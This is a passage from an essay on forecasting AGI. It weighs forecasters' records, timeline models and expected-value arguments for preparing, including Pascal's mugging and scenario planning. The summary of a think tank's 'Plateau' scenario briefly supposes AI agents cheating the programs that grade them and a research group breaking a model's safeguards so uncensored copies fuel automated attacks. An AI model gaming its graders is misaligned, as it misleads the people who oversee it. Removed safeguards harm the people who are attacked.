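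Software forecasts went a similar way. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "80% time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes four times out of five, measured in hours of a human expert's time. In LEAP's round of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the round had closed. By May the forecast had not been exceeded, but more than seven months of the year remained. In October, Todd thought the horizon was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year.

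METR's own staff did not forecast much better. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by a METR forecaster writing on Planned Obsolescence, says that software predictions made in mid-January looked much too conservative a month later.

### One surprise and a run of them

A forecast of 2.3% allows for the event to happen, so AI's gold medal does not by itself show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. If all 38 questions in the tournament had been about independent events with a 2.3% chance, the probability of at least one happening would have been

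1 − 0.977^38 ≈ 59%.

Anyone who searches a long list for its most surprising outcome will probably find one.

If a reader had picked out the Olympiad question beforehand, the result would be more informative. Suppose the reader had a 20% suspicion that superforecasters underrate AI, so badly that AI achievements they put at 2.3% actually happen 20% of the time. After the gold medal, the suspicion should rise to

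(0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.023) ≈ 68%.

That is a large change, but it leaves a considerable chance that the superforecasters were just unlucky.

Several errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck than a single error. If the four AI outcomes in the tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500. But the outcomes were closely connected. The same companies built the same kind of model for all four, so one mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve could have made every forecast too low. With the strongest possible connection, the superforecasters' chance for all four would equal their chance for the least likely outcome, 2.3%. The chance their forecasts imply is therefore somewhere between 1 in 32,000 and 2.3%.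 The four errors suggest a bias, but they are much weaker evidence of one than four independent errors would be.

Todd also forecast too little progress, and he gives two reasons. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a system's score doubles every few months, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects the score to keep growing by two percentage points at a time will predict far too little progress. Forecasters can correct both mistakes, and Todd says his later forecasts were more accurate.

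Other forecasters did not make them. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
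| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters both overestimated and underestimated progress, but the largest errors were underestimates. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the table doesn't support short timelines in general. Being excellent at predicting next year's test scores doesn't necessarily give someone special insight into when AGI will arrive.

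Some prominent predictions were still too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the most prominent claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about ordinary forecasters. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but not by much. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

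Repeated underestimates of progress are a reason to move forecast dates earlier, but they barely change the estimate of someone who has truly ruled AGI out, since doubling the hazard only raises 1% to 2%. The surprises do more to weaken the reasons behind the 1%. Anyone who based it partly on machines being unable to find original proofs now needs a different reason.

### Forecasters in late 2026

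The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives rapidly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, three of its members, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assume that the companies go as fast as they technically can.

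| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their simplest model starts with how much AI speeds up programmers. Call the speed-up u, so that u = 2 means they work twice as fast, and assume that u − 1 doubles every D months. The time until the speed-up reaches a target U is then

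D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central estimates are u = 2, D = 5 and U = 20. They put the date 5 × log₂(19), or about 21, months after August 2026, in May 2028. The starting speed-up, u, is very uncertain. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks its method missed some of the benefit. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, while keeping u at 2 but doubling D moves it to early 2030. For the date to be two centuries away, D would have to be about 47 years. A sceptic would do better to argue that the trend will stop before the speed-up reaches 20, or that an Automated Coder would still be a long way from AGI.

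The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be more cautious than the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI quotes his earlier remark that models were getting more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, "but more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict." In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, so his new forecast is an interpretation of the same results and should not count as further evidence.

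Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, had argued that AGI would take several decades. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in late November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

### Beyond mathematics and code

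The main objection to drawing conclusions about AGI from this is that mathematics and programming are unusually easy to learn by practice. A computer can check a formal proof, and it can test a program by running it. An AI system can therefore attempt millions of problems and find out immediately which attempts succeeded. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day. Nobody can check a business strategy or a school reform that way. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

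History gives this objection some support. In 1956 Simon and his colleagues had a program that proved theorems in logic. This was a real achievement, but the ability did not carry over to most other work, and Simon's 1965 forecast failed. Recent forecasts have also been more accurate about economic effects than about test results. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. This is what one would expect if AI were much better at tests than at jobs, though the only reason might be that companies adopt technology slowly.

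The objection is strongest against anyone who treats the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AGI is a year or two away. It supports a delay of centuries far less well. When researchers introduced the MATH problems in 2021, the best language models solved about 7% of them, and five years later AI was proving famous theorems. If AI started from a similarly low level in some other kind of work and learned it ten times more slowly, it would take fifty years. It would take two hundred only if AI learned forty times more slowly, with no help from better methods or from AI systems that can already write software and do mathematics.

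The sceptic has one advantage in this comparison, because AGI needs most or all cognitive abilities, and a single important one that improves very slowly, or stops improving, could delay it for a long time. The record of forecasts can't rule this out, since researchers have no comparable scores for most kinds of work. But unmeasured progress could as easily be fast as slow, so the missing scores don't justify 99% confidence in a delay. Erdil has argued for years that test scores are a poor guide to how soon machines will replace human workers, yet his median forecast is still only fourteen years away.

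## Deciding what to do when AGI cannot be ruled out

People who expect AGI in 2030, 2040 or 2150 all have to decide what, if anything, to do about it now. Bostrom presented his third claim, that human-level AI deserves serious attention, as following from his first two, about its probability and consequences. But an event can be likely and immensely important without deserving much attention if nothing anyone does now would affect it, as with the Sun eventually making the Earth uninhabitable.

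The inference therefore also needs the premise that attention to AGI now can do some good without excessive effort or sacrifice. How hard this premise is to satisfy depends on what counts as attention. Bostrom asked for fairly little. When Ravetz welcomed his article as a chance to outline "the lines of struggle", Bostrom objected that people understood too little about the consequences to start taking sides, and should study them with open minds. He added that even if AI increased overall risk, one would have to weigh its benefits and ask whether slowing it down would make the world safer. A law that restricts AI research would require much more sacrifice than a few philosophers' working hours, so it needs a much stronger case.

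### The credence at which preparing pays

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparing for AGI over the next twenty years. If AGI arrives in that time, it will cause $100 billion of damage without preparation and $50 billion with it. If AGI doesn't arrive, preparation saves nothing. If the government's credence in AGI within twenty years is p, it should expect preparation to save p × $50 billion. This exceeds the cost when p is above 2%.

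| Credence in AGI within 20 years | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.05 billion | −$0.95 billion |
| 1% | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 2% | $1 billion | 0 |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 20% | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 80% | $40 billion | $39 billion |

Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance and someone who gives it an 80% chance should both support the spending, but they may disagree about spending more. If another $10 billion would prevent a further $25 billion of damage in the event of AGI, it is worth spending only if the chance of AGI is above 40%.

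In general, the break-even credence is the cost of preparing divided by the damage that preparation would prevent. How well preparation works therefore matters as much as how likely AGI is. If preparation prevented only 2% of the damage instead of half, the break-even credence would rise from 2% to 50%.

The credence also has to be for the period that the preparations would cover. Someone who assumes a constant hazard rate and a median arrival time of 200 years gives AGI about a 7% chance within twenty years, and should prepare in this example. Someone else with the same median might think that AGI is practically impossible before 2100 and much more likely afterwards. They haven't ruled out AGI in the coming centuries, but they have no reason to pay for preparations that will last only until 2046.

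In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) makes a more realistic calculation. US government agencies value an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. Jones assumes that AI poses a single risk of human extinction in ten years' time, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. He gives no weight to future generations. If the risk is 1%, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If it is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3%, and if it is 0.1%, to spend nothing. The best level of spending falls to zero when the risk is below about 0.24%, or 0.33% by Jones's simplified formula.

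These figures are risks of extinction, not chances of AGI. If AGI would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, a 0.24% risk of extinction corresponds to about a 5% chance of AGI within ten years. Most forecasters in recent panels and surveys probably give AGI a higher chance than that. But the person who assumes a constant hazard and a median of 200 years gives it a 3.4% chance, and on these figures should spend nothing yet.

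The least certain input is again how well the spending works, which nobody has measured. If the spending were only a fifth as effective as assumed, the best amount would be zero even at a 1% risk. In Jones's ten million simulations with widely varying inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them. The calculation gives good reason to take the risk seriously, but it can't justify a particular budget.

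### Pascal and the mugger

Expected-value reasoning can also lead to absurd conclusions, and Bostrom himself wrote one of the best-known examples. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal with extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that this is true. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is

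10^18 × 10^−16 − 1 = 99 happy days,

and he hands over the wallet. A lower credence would not have saved him, because the mugger could have promised more.

Many people give AGI a much higher chance than Pascal gave the mugger's story. A 5% chance is 500 trillion times as large as his. Their case for preparing therefore doesn't rely, as critics might suspect, on multiplying a tiny chance by trillions of future lives. The stakes don't have to be astronomical either. In the government example, the possible damage was only a hundred times the cost of preparing, and Jones counted only people alive today. One test is to put a modest limit on the stakes and see whether preparing is still worthwhile. For someone who gives AGI a one-in-a-billion chance, it would not be, and an appeal to vast stakes would then be Pascalian. With a chance that small, it is also easy to imagine the opposite story, such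 as a stranger who will reward Pascal for keeping his wallet.

A harder version of the objection concerns the chance that one person's action makes any difference. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. This mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect it, rather than on magic. Someone who gives $100 to AI safety research may be in a similar position even if AGI is very likely, because the donation itself may have only a tiny chance of changing the outcome.

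EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* replies that working on such causes is not fundamentally different from voting. One vote almost never decides an election, yet few people consider voting a form of mugging. This reply is good when many small contributions add up to a substantial effect, as votes do, but weaker if the whole project has almost no chance of success. The objection applies much less to a government that can pass laws and fund laboratories than to a single donor.

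### Other uses for the same attention

Attention to AGI might distract from more urgent problems. A *Nature* editorial discussed in *Big Bang, Low Bar* made this complaint, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. They were much more concerned about present harms than about existential risk, and the catastrophic headlines did not distract them from those harms. This is reassuring about public opinion, but the experiments did not measure how officials divide their budgets or how researchers choose their careers, where money and time given to AGI can't also go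 to present harms.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can derive the probability of extinction from AI from similar past events or an established theory. They conclude that the estimates are guesses, and that a government owes the public a better justification for imposing costly rules, for instance on companies that release open models.

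They also show that a track record can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a figure below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling which is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score. This is a serious problem for calculations like Jones's, because if the true risk were one in a million, a forecaster with this habit would raise the recommended spending from nothing to 15.8% of GDP.

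The objection is weaker against the simple claim that AGI deserves attention. Estimates of when AGI will arrive are also partly guesswork, but even if an estimate of 30% is ten times too high, the corrected figure of 3% is still above the 2% break-even point in the government example. Unreliable numbers don't favour inaction either. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology points out that if the risk is so uncertain, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The same reader quotes the view that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Someone who expects AGI in 2300 could accept that view.

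### Preparing too early

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes a leading AI researcher who was no more worried about intelligent machines than about "overpopulation on Mars". The comparison suggests that people who prepare too early won't know what they are preparing for. This concern has some merit. For example, Bostrom's 1998 guess about how AI would learn was wrong, and detailed safety plans based on it would probably have helped little with today's language models.

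Regulating too early can waste effort and do harm. Sarma and colleagues warn that it can favour large companies over start-ups, because large companies can afford to comply, and that nobody can count the inventions a rule has discouraged. They also point out that people can use a possible catastrophe to defend almost any amount of precaution.

Waiting also has risks, because the evidence that settles when AGI will arrive may come too late to use. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gives a range of 3 to 100 years for transformative AI, with a 20% chance that it falls outside that range. He compares an official who picks the most convenient date to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

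Ord recommends that governments do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1-in-5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. New research fields and organisations can take longer and achieve more. If AI comes late, it will arrive in a world with different leaders, companies and technology, so general skills and institutions are more likely to stay useful than plans that depend on the current ones.

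### Planning without agreed probabilities

Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AGI, using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to find the most probable date. Planners would choose plausible, high-impact futures for which they are badly prepared, then look for policies that work in many of them. Government staff who can test AI systems would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety rules that take effect immediately make more sense if transformative AI is close, and planners who favour them should state that assumption.

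They should also decide what evidence would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for anyone who assumes that AGI is far off: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. But they are wary of automatic responses and would rather use such indicators to guide regular reviews. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Regular reviews are more flexible, but officials can easily ignore a warning that doesn't oblige them to act.

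The right time to act also depends on the policy. Security measures should take effect when a laboratory first demonstrates a dangerous ability, before anyone sells it. Help for workers who lose their jobs can wait until the losses appear in the statistics, but governments need years to set up the insurance and retraining.

Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that AI will keep improving, and they do not develop a scenario in which it stagnates. *The future of AI* (2025), by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes one. CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. It turned each factor into a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 possible combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest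 into about ten stories, and revised them with the help of 20 experts. The result was five scenarios with two endings each. Besides the stagnation scenario, there is one in which a few companies dominate, one in which an accident leads to diplomacy, one in which the United States and China race each other, and one in which AI research accelerates until it produces superintelligence.

In the fifth, "Plateau", AI progress stalls. Developers run out of good training data, AI agents learn to cheat the programs that grade them, and investors lose interest. In 2027 the leading company makes a last attempt with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending the attempt disappoints, share prices collapse, and by 2029 AI has become a useful, ordinary tool. In the other it succeeds well enough that a rival releases a similar model openly. A research group breaks the model's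 safeguards, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them in a wave of automated attacks. Better cybersecurity would help in both endings, though neither includes AGI.

CFG's story "Plateau" begins with AI progress levelling off by late 2026, but in reality AI was proving famous theorems at that time. A plateau could still come later. But the story ends in 2029, so it describes a stall of a few years and offers little guidance to someone who expects AGI to take centuries.

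### What planners lose without probabilities

CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided not to, so that readers would concentrate on the possibilities and the decisions that lead to them. This avoids an argument about numbers that nobody can settle, but readers may supply their own, and some may assume that each of the five scenarios has a 20% chance. The selection doesn't support that assumption, since CFG left out a future with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, for example, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy.

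Planners can hardly avoid estimating probabilities when a policy would help in one scenario and do harm in another. Suppose a strict licensing law would prevent $100 billion of damage if AI advances rapidly, but would cost $20 billion in lost benefits if it stalls. If these are the only two possibilities, the law is worthwhile when the chance of rapid progress is above 20/120, or about 17%. Planners need to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold, but they don't need an exact forecast. They also need to know what the law would change, so Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that compare what happens under different policies.

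One way to choose without probabilities is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same scenario. Passing the law risks a regret of $20 billion and rejecting it risks $100 billion, so planners using this rule would pass the law. But if someone adds a third scenario in which the law causes $150 billion of damage, the planners would have to reject it, however far-fetched the new scenario is. Pascal's mugger could exploit this rule even more easily, because he would not need Pascal to believe him at all. Planners can exclude his threat by considering only plausible scenarios, but deciding which scenarios are plausible requires a rough judgement of their probability.
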